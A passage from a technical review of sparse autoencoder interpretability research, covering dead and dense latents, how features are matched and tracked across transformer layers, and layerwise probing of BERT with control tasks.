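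In the ESM3 layers with many dead latents, most of those latents were already dead before the first training step, when the dictionary had learned nothing about the model. The dead latents are therefore weak evidence that ESM3's early layers contain fewer concepts.

The cause is a constant offset in the activations. Let μ be the mean activation and w a latent's encoder direction. Before training, when the biases are zero, the latent's input is

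w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The term w · μ is the same for every token, while w · (x − μ) varies. Suppose one entry of the activation is always about 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large entry gets −10 from that entry, and the other entries can rarely raise the total above zero. With a weight of +0.01, it gets +10 and fires on almost every token.

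Simon and colleagues measure the offset by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. The encoder directions start out random, so the shifts roughly follow a normal distribution, and they vary γ times as much between latents as the signal varies between tokens. In a sample of N tokens, a latent's largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, with C ≈ 4.26 for N = 100,000. A latent never fires if its shift is further below zero than that. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

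share dead = Φ(−C/γ)

This gives almost 0% for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15. The percentage can't exceed 50%, because half of the latents have a positive shift.

TopK dictionaries have a stricter condition, since a latent must also be among the k largest of all n latents on at least one token. For them,

share dead ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42, so the share is 94% for γ = 5 and 98% for γ = 15. At layer 9 of ESM3, where γ is about 15, about 98% of latents were in fact dead at the start.

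Across 454 layers from 19 models, the rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 for the ReLU condition and 0.89 for the TopK condition. The ReLU formula overestimates the number of dead latents where the signal has occasional extreme values, because these can make a latent fire even if its shift is very negative. In ESM3, such values are most common in the middle layers, so the formula's error changes with depth.

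### Dead latents in language models

Only 87 of the 454 layers come from language models, all of them small: GPT-2, two Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT, a text encoder. Simon and colleagues don't list γ for each layer of these models, but they give the starting share of dead latents at a few layers.

| Model | Layer (embedding = 0) | Layers in model | Dead before training |
|---|---|---|---|
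| Pythia-70M | 2 | 6 | 3.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 18 | 24 | 10.3% |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 12 | 32.7% |
| ModernBERT | 5 | 22 | 67.5% |
| ModernBERT | 16 | 22 | 55.1% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 20 | 28 | 34.5% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 25 | 28 | 51.3% |

The share falls from the earlier layer to the later one in ModernBERT but rises in ModernBERT-Large. Two layers per model are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect language models to show the steep fall seen in ESM3. None of these models belongs to the Gemma, Llama or Qwen families, which have the largest public suites.

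Anyone who measures γ in those families should first rescale every token's vector to the same length, because a few very long vectors inflate σ and make the offset look smaller than it is. In DINOv3-7B, an image model, skipping this step reversed the correlation between γ and dead latents, to −0.61.

### Recovery during training

Many latents that start out dead later recover. Simon and colleagues were able to avoid dead latents altogether in the dictionaries they trained on the middle layers of language models.

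A dead latent receives no gradient, so it can recover only when something else in the dictionary changes. Latents that just miss the top k recover fairly quickly, because the active latents shrink until the near misses enter the top k. Latents with a negative input recover only after the dictionary's bias has learned the mean, which takes much longer. On synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

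How quickly dead latents recover also depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% dead latents, but the mean is 160 times as long in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3. Two layers of one model with the same γ could therefore end up with very different numbers of dead latents, although the rescaling in the Gemma and Llama suites should reduce this problem.

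Subtracting the mean from the start removes the cause of the problem. It lowered the starting share from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3 and from 98% to less than 5% in AlphaFold3. But in models where a few tokens have very large vectors, the ordinary mean is a poor estimate of the centre. At layer 16 of ModernBERT, subtracting it raised the share from 55% to 89%, while subtracting the geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme values, lowered it to zero.

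Some latents stay dead because the activations vary along too few directions, and only latents aligned with those directions ever reach the top k. In Evo1, a DNA model in which four directions hold 99% of the variance, 73% of latents were dead before training. A milder form of the same problem left 20% to 26% of latents dead at layer 1 of four image and protein models. In these cases, dead latents reflect the shape of the layer's activations, not the number of concepts in the layer.

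### Dead latents and the number of concepts

A dictionary with 32,000 latents, 70% of them dead, can represent at most 9,600 concepts with one latent each, but the layer itself may represent more. For example, Simon and colleagues tested several dictionaries on layer 24 of ESM3, checking how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent. An ordinary dictionary with 8,192 latents captured 73. After they subtracted the mean, a dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100, and one with 8,192 captured 127.

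Changing the training method can have a similar effect in language models. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead latents in standard ReLU dictionaries with 4,096 latents, and almost none when a constraint was added to training. The experiments used layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

The dead share also depends on the dictionary's size. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that 85%, 90% and 94% of latents were dead in dictionaries of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents for the attention output at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B. The number of live latents still rose from about 2,500 to 3,900. Attention outputs had far more dead latents than the residual stream, so a comparison of layers also has to use the same activation site throughout.

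A layer with a high share of dead latents effectively has a smaller dictionary than its neighbours, and smaller dictionaries tend to have broader latents. If early layers have more dead latents than middle ones, this difference in size could explain some of the apparent difference in the kinds of feature they contain.

### Dense latents and the activations behind them

The offset that silences some latents makes others fire on every token, so dense latents could also be an accident of training. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

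1. They trained a TopK dictionary on the residual stream and found its dense latents, with 10% of tokens as the cut-off.
2. They removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left.
3. As a control, they trained another dictionary after removing the directions of an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The dictionary from step 2 had far fewer dense latents than the original, while the control still had many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. Dense latents therefore come from something in the activations, rather than appearing in any dictionary regardless of its input. The test can't distinguish a meaningful signal from a constant offset, because removing the directions removes both.

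*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that dictionaries trained from different random starting values learned different dense latents that spanned the same subspace. A label for one dense latent may therefore describe an arbitrary mixture of several signals.

Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs, with both latents of a pair covering a single direction. Sun and colleagues gave each latent a score:

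pair score = largest value of (cosine of the encoder directions × cosine of the decoder directions), over all other latents

If both cosines are about −0.97, the score is 0.94. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also held in GPT-2 and with both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. There can therefore be almost twice as many dense latents as dense signals.

### Kinds of dense latent by layer

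Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using a separate test for each class.

| Class | What the latents track or change | Test | Layers (0 to 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 | Sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10; start of text throughout |
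| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Early, especially 0 to 4 |
| Context binding | The current topic within a passage | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the right way | About 12 to 17 |
| Entropy | How evenly the model spreads its predictions | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies where the output matrix has least effect | Last layers |
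| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter | Dense only in the last layer |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Typically one pair per layer |

This order resembles the common summary, but the position latents fit its early part badly, because a latent that tracks distance from the start of a paragraph can't be predicted from the last few tokens. Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks into a text and found that a paragraph latent at layer 5 didn't respond to them, so it apparently tracked real paragraph breaks rather than the newline token.

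In one text, a pair of context-binding latents at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Such a pair may mark which of two topics is current, whatever the topics are.

To test this, Sun and colleagues had the model continue texts of at least 400 tokens while they steered towards one side of a pair or the other. A language model judged which side's earlier passages the continuation resembled. It found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. The meaning of these latents therefore seems to depend on the text, although they might instead represent something general that is hard to put into words. If they do bind to topics, a label based on passages from many texts would be vague even though the latent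 has a precise role.

The entropy latents work through the final normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its length. Suppose a vector has a part of length 3 that the output matrix reads and a perpendicular part of length 4 that it hardly reads. The whole vector has length 5, so after division the readable part has length 0.6. Without the perpendicular part, it would have length 1. The perpendicular part therefore shrinks the differences between the model's logits and makes its predictions less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents, the entropy of the predictions fell, but it fell much less when they held the normalisation factor fixed.

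At layer 25, the last layer, 21 alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents, so there are about 105 dense latents. They are only 0.6% of the dictionary, but each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so more than ten of them are active on an average token. The entropy class makes up another 40% of the dense latents, so up to 60% of them help shape the output.

Across the whole model, however, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Their tests may also work better at some depths than others. A latent passes the context-binding test only if steering it changes the text, and steering generally works less well in early layers, so the test could miss similar latents there.

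### How often latents fire from the first layer to the last

The share of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B peaks briefly in layers 0 to 4, stays stable from layer 5 to 23, and rises in the last two layers. The early peaks consist largely of meaningful-word latents that fire just often enough to count as dense. These peaks disappear when the cut-off for counting as dense is raised to 20%, and Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in training. The final rise fits the appearance of the alphabet and entropy latents.

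The signals that dense latents carry can change across layers even when the number of dense latents is stable. Sun and colleagues measured the angle between the subspaces of the densest latents for every pair of layers. They found three groups of layers with small angles inside each group: layers 0 to 4, layers 10 to 22 and the last few layers. Subspaces of randomly chosen non-dense latents were almost perpendicular between all layers, so the grouping isn't a general property of these dictionaries.

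This is some of the most direct evidence for three stages, because it doesn't rely on labels or token lists. But it covers only a few latents in one model, and layers 5 to 9 look more like a gradual transition than a boundary.

### Removing dense latents with a penalty

In the Gemma Scope 2 residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 3, by contrast, McDougall and colleagues found that they could eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. They added an aggressive penalty on high firing frequencies to the training loss.

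Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had introduced this kind of penalty in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025). The usual L0 penalty depends only on the average firing frequency. Take a dictionary with 1,000 latents and an L0 of 10. Every latent could fire on 1% of tokens, or ten latents could fire on 50% and the rest on about 0.5%. The L0 penalty is the same in both cases. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency f:

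penalty ∝ sum of (f + f²/f₀)

Here f₀ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes important. With f₀ = 0.1, the sum is 11 for the even dictionary and about 35 for the uneven one, so training now favours the even dictionary.

At layer 20 of 42 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the penalty removed most of the latents that fire very often, left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

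If dense signals are part of the activations, they must end up in either the dictionary or the reconstruction error. The dictionary's bias can absorb a constant offset, but not a signal that varies with position or topic. Some of that signal may end up in the error, but the small increase in error suggests that most of it is still in the dictionary, spread over latents that each fire less often. For example, six latents that each cover a different stretch of a sentence could replace one that fires throughout its first half. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that the new latents may be just as hard to interpret as the old ones. When a commenter objected that such splitting would move the dictionary further from the model's own features, they agreed that this was plausible.

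Researchers could check this directly by training two dictionaries on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, one with the penalty and one without. They could then take the dense subspace from the dictionary trained without the penalty and measure how well the other dictionary reconstructs it and how many latents it uses to do so.

Until someone does this, we can't tell from the absence of dense latents in Gemma Scope 2 whether Gemma 3 has fewer dense signals than Gemma 2, or whether they increase before the output. If splitting is common, it could also distort other comparisons of layers. The last two layers of Gemma 2 2B have the most dense latents, so a penalised dictionary would probably use more ordinary latents there to replace them. Counting latents by kind would then give a higher number of output-related latents in the last layers, even if nothing in the model had changed.

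## Following features from one layer to the next

Two neighbouring layers can have the same proportion of each kind of latent even if every latent in the second layer is new. Counting latents by kind therefore can't show whether a model keeps its features, replaces them gradually or replaces many at once. Turnover should be high at a few layers and low in between if the layers form stages with sharp boundaries, and more evenly spread if features change gradually with depth.

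To measure turnover, researchers have to match each latent with its counterpart at the next layer. They do this by comparing either the latents' decoder vectors or when the latents activate.

### Decoder similarity and co-activation

Decoder similarity is the cosine between two latents' decoder directions, so computing it requires only the dictionaries' weights. A feature that no block changes should keep its direction in the residual stream.

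Co-activation requires running text through the model. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used four measures of it. Suppose a latent at layer 5 fires on 100 tokens, a latent at layer 6 fires on 80, and both fire on 76 of them. Three of the measures are then:

- Jaccard similarity, the tokens on which both fire as a share of those on which either fires: 76 / (100 + 80 − 76) = 0.73
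- Sufficiency, how often the later latent fires when the earlier one does: 76 / 100 = 0.76
- Necessity, how often the earlier latent fires when the later one does: 76 / 80 = 0.95

The fourth is the Pearson correlation, which also takes the strength of the activations into account.

If the two decoder directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.64. With a cut-off of 0.7, the layer 6 latent would count as new, although it rarely fires without the layer 5 latent.

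Comparing latents by decoder direction and by when they fire can give opposite results. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Their proof concerns two dictionaries for the same site, so the two measures can disagree even when no layer separates the dictionaries.

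### Turnover in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues compared residual-stream dictionaries at all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens. Some latents persist across several layers. One chain of latents for "panic" runs from layer 0 to layer 5, and each latent has a correlation of at least 0.96 with the next. GPT-3.5 labelled the layer 2 latent as the word "panic" and the layer 4 latent as words for urgency or crisis. These latents fire on nearly the same tokens, so someone reading only the labels might wrongly conclude that the feature had changed from a word to an idea.

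When two latents needed a correlation of at least 0.95 to count as a match, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues chose this cut-off by judging when the GPT-3.5 labels of two latents seemed equivalent, but they found that these labels were often inaccurate. A latent that has a correlation of 0.94 with its successor counts as one disappearance and one appearance, so the method probably overstates how much changes.

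Other latents seem to combine earlier ones. A layer 2 latent for Estonia almost never fires unless two layer 1 latents for Baltic places also fire, which resembles an AND gate. A layer 1 latent for the word "Life" almost always fires when either of two layer 0 latents does, which resembles an OR gate. The measures don't fully establish either gate. High necessity shows that the Estonia latent needs both inputs, but not that both are enough to make it fire, and the "Life" latent might also fire when neither of its inputs does.

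Latents can also become more specific. One at layer 2 fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 fires only on "evidence" in court cases. Balcells and colleagues give examples of combination and specialisation but don't count them, so we can't tell from these which is more common at which depth.

A latent may seem to disappear because the next dictionary failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues tested this by looking for the directions of lost latents in the next layer's reconstruction error. They found no sign of them, which makes this explanation unlikely. But if the next dictionary reconstructs the same direction from several other latents, the error will be small even though the feature is still there.

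The latents that persist may tend to be the most literal. Cho and colleagues compared the labels of matched latents at layers 5 and 6 and found an average similarity of 0.682 for the most persistent pairs and 0.157 for the least persistent. The persistent pairs were overwhelmingly for single tokens in names, such as "Cruz" and "Scott". Persistent latents could therefore give a misleading picture of how the model handles more abstract features.

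### Matches and new latents in Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents using only weights. They used the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,000 latents at each of the 26 layers, and paired the latents one to one to minimize the total squared distance between their weights. Activation vectors grow longer with depth, and the latents' thresholds grow with them. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiplied each decoder direction by its latent's threshold before measuring distances, which improved the matches.

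A language model then compared the public labels of each pair. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first layers, and the number that did began to rise only after layer 10. From layer 10 on, the similarity between a latent and its later matches declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches mainly to uneven sparsity. The dictionaries for layers 0 to 4 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125. When they chose dictionaries with more similar values, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better. But L0 stays between 68 and 73 from layer 5 to layer 9, where matches were still poor, so uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation. Bad labels may be another cause. Matched latents in the early layers fired together to some extent, even where their labels had almost nothing in common.

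One-to-one matching has a further limitation, which is that every latent gets a partner even if it has no real counterpart. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, instead looked for the most similar decoder direction at three places: the residual stream of the previous layer, the MLP output and the attention output. The results suggest where a latent comes from:

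- Carried over: there is a close match only in the previous residual stream.
- Processed: there are close matches in the previous residual stream and in a block's output.
- New: there is a close match only in a block's output.
- Unexplained: there is no close match anywhere.

Laptev and colleagues checked these origins against real text. They took latents that were active in general text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, and recorded which of their matches were also active. Many active latents in layers 0 to 5 had no active match. The mix of origins was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16, more latents came only from the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came only from the MLP, which suggests that the last layers create fewer new features.

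These three bands resemble stages, but the first boundary is doubtful because it falls close to where L0 levels off in the dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues used. Laptev and colleagues used the same Gemma Scope suite at the same width. The later change is easier to trust because L0 hardly varies between layers 5 and 24.

| Study | Model | Method | Earlier layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
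| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small (12 layers) | Correlation of activations | More than half of latents appear or disappear per layer | Up to 80% appear or disappear |
| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | Distance between weights, checked with labels | Almost no matches with the same meaning | More matches after layer 10 |
| Laptev and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | Decoder similarity, checked with activations | Many latents of unclear origin up to layer 5 | Fewer new latents after layer 18 |

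Latents in GPT-2 small thus appear to change most in the later layers, while more of those in Gemma 2 2B appear to persist there. This may reflect a difference between the models or between the methods used to study them. For example, a feature could keep its direction but fire on a slightly different set of tokens at each layer. It would then count as persisting under decoder similarity but not under a strict correlation cut-off. Running the co-activation measures on Gemma 2 2B would help separate these explanations.

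Decoder similarity has its own weakness in identifying new latents. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for combinations in Pythia-160M where a residual-stream latent at layer 7 and an MLP-output latent at layer 8 jointly affect a residual-stream latent at layer 8, the target. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of 38,125 such combinations, the target's decoder similarity to each of the other two latents was below 0.7.

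High similarity was still good evidence of a connection, although low similarity was little evidence against one. When the MLP latent and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7, 70.2% of the combinations had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. The 88.0% is a share of combinations, not of latents, because one target can belong to many combinations. In a smaller test on layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues checked only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations, that share was 53.6%.

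### How separate training splits one feature

Each dictionary learns its own way of dividing up the activations, so a feature that the model carries unchanged through three layers may become one latent at the first, two at the second and three at the third. Suppose the layer 5 dictionary has a single latent for "panic", while the layer 6 dictionary has one latent for panic in financial news and another for panic elsewhere. If all three have the same decoder direction, decoder similarity shows a perfect match. Suvorikova and colleagues give a formula for the co-activation similarity between the original latent and one of its parts:

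similarity = √(the part's share of the original latent's squared activation)

Two equal halves each score √0.5, or 0.71. For latents that rarely fire, this measure is almost the same as the Pearson correlation, so a part would need about 90% of the squared activation to pass the cut-off of 0.95. Balcells and colleagues' method would therefore count one latent as disappearing and two as appearing, even though the model had changed nothing. The apparent specialisation of "evidence" into evidence in court could have the same cause.

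Differences in sparsity alone can produce many mismatches. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares pairs of equally wide dictionaries for the same Gemini model, one with 32 or 64 active latents per input and the other with 128. With a decoder similarity cut-off of 0.7, 76% of latents had a match in dictionaries with 512 latents, but only 50% had one in dictionaries with 32,768. Differences in random seed and dictionary width can also cause mismatches. Researchers would need to measure how many latents go unmatched between two dictionaries for the same layer before treating unmatched latents as evidence of change between layers.

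Another way to reduce the problem is to start one layer's dictionary from its neighbour's weights. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, did this for the residual stream in the 12-layer Pythia-160M. With a tenth of the training data, the new dictionaries reconstructed their layers about as well as dictionaries trained from scratch, or better. Many of their latents still activated on the same tokens, and promoted the same tokens, as in the neighbour's dictionary. Neighbouring layers can therefore share far more latents than can be found by comparing independently trained dictionaries. However, some of these latents may have survived only because training started from them, so this method could overstate persistence.

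Ghilardi and colleagues also applied each dictionary to other layers without further training. Each dictionary worked partly on neighbouring layers, and better on the layer before its own than on the layer after. This would fit with each layer keeping most of what it receives and adding something that an earlier layer's dictionary has no latent for.

### One dictionary for all layers

A single dictionary for the whole model removes the need to match features across layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Their main experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 32 active latents per vector. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves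 information.

For a given token, most latents fired at a single layer, but the layer varied from token to token. Lawson and colleagues measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighted by activation. If a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 5 on another, equally strongly, its average layer is 4 and its variance over both tokens is ((3 − 4)² + (5 − 4)²) / 2 = 1. On either token alone, the variance is 0. If the latent had fired equally at both layers on both tokens, the variance would be 1 for each token alone and for the two together.

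On average, a latent's variance for one token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. Its variance over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance over all latents together. The typical latent was therefore spread over much of the model, which is hard to reconcile with each stage having a separate set of features.

This may be because the model finishes some computations sooner than others. Busigin and Pinter found that words with more fragments take more layers to assemble, so a latent for whole words could fire at an earlier layer on "poor" than on a word with six fragments. Lawson and colleagues did not test this.

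In larger models, latents were generally spread over more layers, and the vectors at neighbouring layers were more alike. The trend depends on the measure, however. The entropy of a latent's distribution over layers rose only slightly with model size, and the share of layers at which a latent fired often did not clearly rise.

The narrow range for each token should also be interpreted with caution. Each vector can use only 32 latents, so a feature that persists can drop out of the dictionary's code when 32 others are stronger. A single dictionary could also learn separate latents for the same feature at different layers. Lawson and colleagues found few pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, which is evidence against simple copies, but this check would miss a feature whose direction changes across layers.

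They tried to correct for this turning by first applying the tuned lens to each layer's vectors. For a single token, this spread latents over more layers, as one might expect. Over all tokens, however, each latent became more specific to certain layers, with the share of the total variance falling to between 37% and 41%. The correction therefore weakens the evidence against separate sets of features.

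Crosscoders also avoid the need to match features between layers. Lindsey and colleagues introduced them in 2024, and *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a way to follow features across layers. A crosscoder reads several layers and gives each latent a single activation shared by all of them, but a separate decoder vector for each layer. If a latent's decoder vector is long at layers 4 to 9 and close to zero elsewhere, the feature spans six layers.

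This span is fixed for each latent, so it can't show a feature arriving at layer 3 for one token and layer 8 for another. Lawson and colleagues first tried a similar design, which joined the vectors from all layers into one, and abandoned it partly for this reason. They also doubted that a single code suits all layers, because a token's vector may mostly represent the token itself in early layers and its context in later ones. The multilingual overlap results came from cross-layer transcoders, which have a related design.

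### Features that fade and return

A feature can also fade from the residual stream and partly return in later layers, which doesn't fit a steady progression from tokens to concepts to predictions. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained dictionaries on the residual stream at several layers of Pythia-12B and applied each one to all 36 layers. Latents from layers 0 and 2 were highly active in the early layers, faded through the middle of the model and partly returned in the later layers, especially at the output. Latents from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their own layer, while those from layer 30 stayed active over a broader range of late layers.

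The return makes sense if the first layers work with particular tokens to process the input and the last layers do so to predict the output. Elhage and colleagues found late neurons that split words back into fragments, which is consistent with this explanation. Tied embeddings can't explain the return, because Pythia has separate input and output embedding matrices.

But these dictionaries are unusually coarse. They have 512 latents for vectors with 5,120 entries, and only one latent can be active at a time. Sawmya and colleagues also used only the final token of exam questions. Each latent covers a broad region of the activations, so its return may show only that early and late vectors are similar overall, not that a specific feature has come back. Testing a wider dictionary on ordinary text could show whether the same latents fire for the same reason in early and late layers.

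Features can also fade sooner in one context than in another. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If features add up, the second prompt should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". In the residual stream of Gemma 3 270M, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun typically disappeared when adjectives came before it, and the loss often grew with depth.

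They then used the same layer's dictionary to look for the lost latents at earlier layers of the longer prompt. About 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for the early and late layers. It was low for the early layers partly because a latent lost at layer 2 could have appeared in only two earlier layers. The dictionary may also misread vectors from layers it wasn't trained on.

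The lost latents that had been active earlier mostly had inputs close to zero on the noun, so the model doesn't seem to suppress them strongly. Bolik and colleagues suggest that the model may already have used many of these features before the layer where they disappear. If so, a dictionary for layer 12 could miss "shovel" features that were active at layer 8, and the number missed would depend on whether the text describes the shovel as yellow.

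## Layerwise probing of BERT and other evidence without dictionaries

Some of the apparent turnover between layers may come from how each dictionary divides up the activations. Methods without dictionaries avoid this problem, so they can help show whether the models themselves progress from tokens to concepts to predictions. The best-known results predate the dictionary studies and concern BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words.

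### Eight tasks across the layers of BERT

To find out where BERT distinguishes nouns from verbs, a researcher can label the words in many sentences, train a separate probe (a small classifier) on each layer's vectors, and compare the probes' accuracy on new sentences. BERT's weights stay fixed.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested BERT-large, which has 24 layers, on eight labelling tasks. The simplest was labelling parts of speech. The others covered types of phrase (constituents), grammatical links between words (dependencies), named entities, who did what to whom (semantic roles), finer properties of those roles, relations between nouns, and which phrases refer to the same thing (coreference).

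Each probe could use a weighted mixture of all the layers, with the embeddings as layer 0. Training set the weights s(ℓ), which add up to 1, and Tenney and colleagues summarised them as

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s(ℓ)

Suppose a model has four layers, and the part-of-speech probe gives layers 0 to 4 the weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its centre of gravity is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6. A coreference probe with the weights 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 has a centre of gravity of 3.15.

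For their other measure, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain in score:

expected layer = Σ ℓ × gain(ℓ) / Σ gain(ℓ)

If the score is 70 with the embeddings alone, 85 with layer 1, 90 with layer 2 and no higher after that, the expected layer is (1 × 15 + 2 × 5) / 20 = 1.25.

Part of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was generally the same in the 12-layer BERT-base, with each task at about the same relative depth. The two measures gave very different depths for the same tasks, with most of the gains in layers 1 to 7 but the largest mixing weights in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough for many examples and that only the difficult ones need later layers.

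Individual sentences can also depart from the order, with a fairly basic label depending on a more advanced one. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after they had labelled Toronto as the thing being smoked.

Later studies found a similar order with other models and methods. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same sequence in a Dutch model and in multilingual BERT, although the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) had BERT predict hidden words from each layer, without training a probe. They also found a similar order, but the layers for syntactic and semantic information varied with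 the hidden word's part of speech.

### Late tasks or widely spread ones

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) found that the expected layer correlated very strongly with the traditional sequence of tasks (r = 0.93), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.32, p = 0.44).

Even the strong correlation may have more to do with how widely a task's gains are spread across layers than with how deep they occur. If all 24 layers of BERT-large contributed equally to a task, its expected layer would be 12.5, although no layer would matter more than another. A task that layer 1 mostly solves would have a much lower expected layer. The sequence from part of speech to coreference could therefore run from tasks with gains concentrated in a few layers to tasks with gains spread across many. Niu and colleagues found that the unevenness of the gains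 across layers correlated almost as strongly with the sequence (r = −0.87). In six of the eight tasks, the largest single gain came at layer 1.

They also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, which had reported surface information in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and semantics in the upper layers. The table gives the layer of the 12-layer model where each probe did best.

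| Level | Task and best layer |
|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length (3), which words are present (4) |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree (6), top-level phrases (7), swapped neighbouring words (9) |
| Semantic | Number of the subject (6), number of the object (7), tense (9), swapped clauses (9), a word that doesn't fit (12) |

The rank correlation between level and best layer was 0.60 across all ten tasks but only 0.27 without the surface tasks. Syntax and semantics overlap so much that there is little evidence for separate stages.

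However, the result depends on which tasks count as semantic. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and number are arguably grammatical. Moving them to the syntactic group would leave two semantic tasks, which peak at layers 9 and 12, while the syntactic tasks would all peak between layers 6 and 9. That pattern looks more like the original claim, though two tasks aren't enough to establish it. The peaks are also shallow. Accuracy on tense varies by no more than 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

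Niu and colleagues then built a probe that weights layers and token positions separately for every sentence, and trained it with 20 random seeds. It again separated surface tasks from the rest but not syntax from semantics. The preferred layer also varied between sentences, by an amount that depended on the seed. In the task of detecting swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another.

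### Separating the probe from the model

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. If "salt" is nearly always a noun in the training sentences, the probe only needs to recognise the word "salt". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. They defined

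selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent model, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. On the control task, their accuracies were 71.2% and 92.8%, so selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer.

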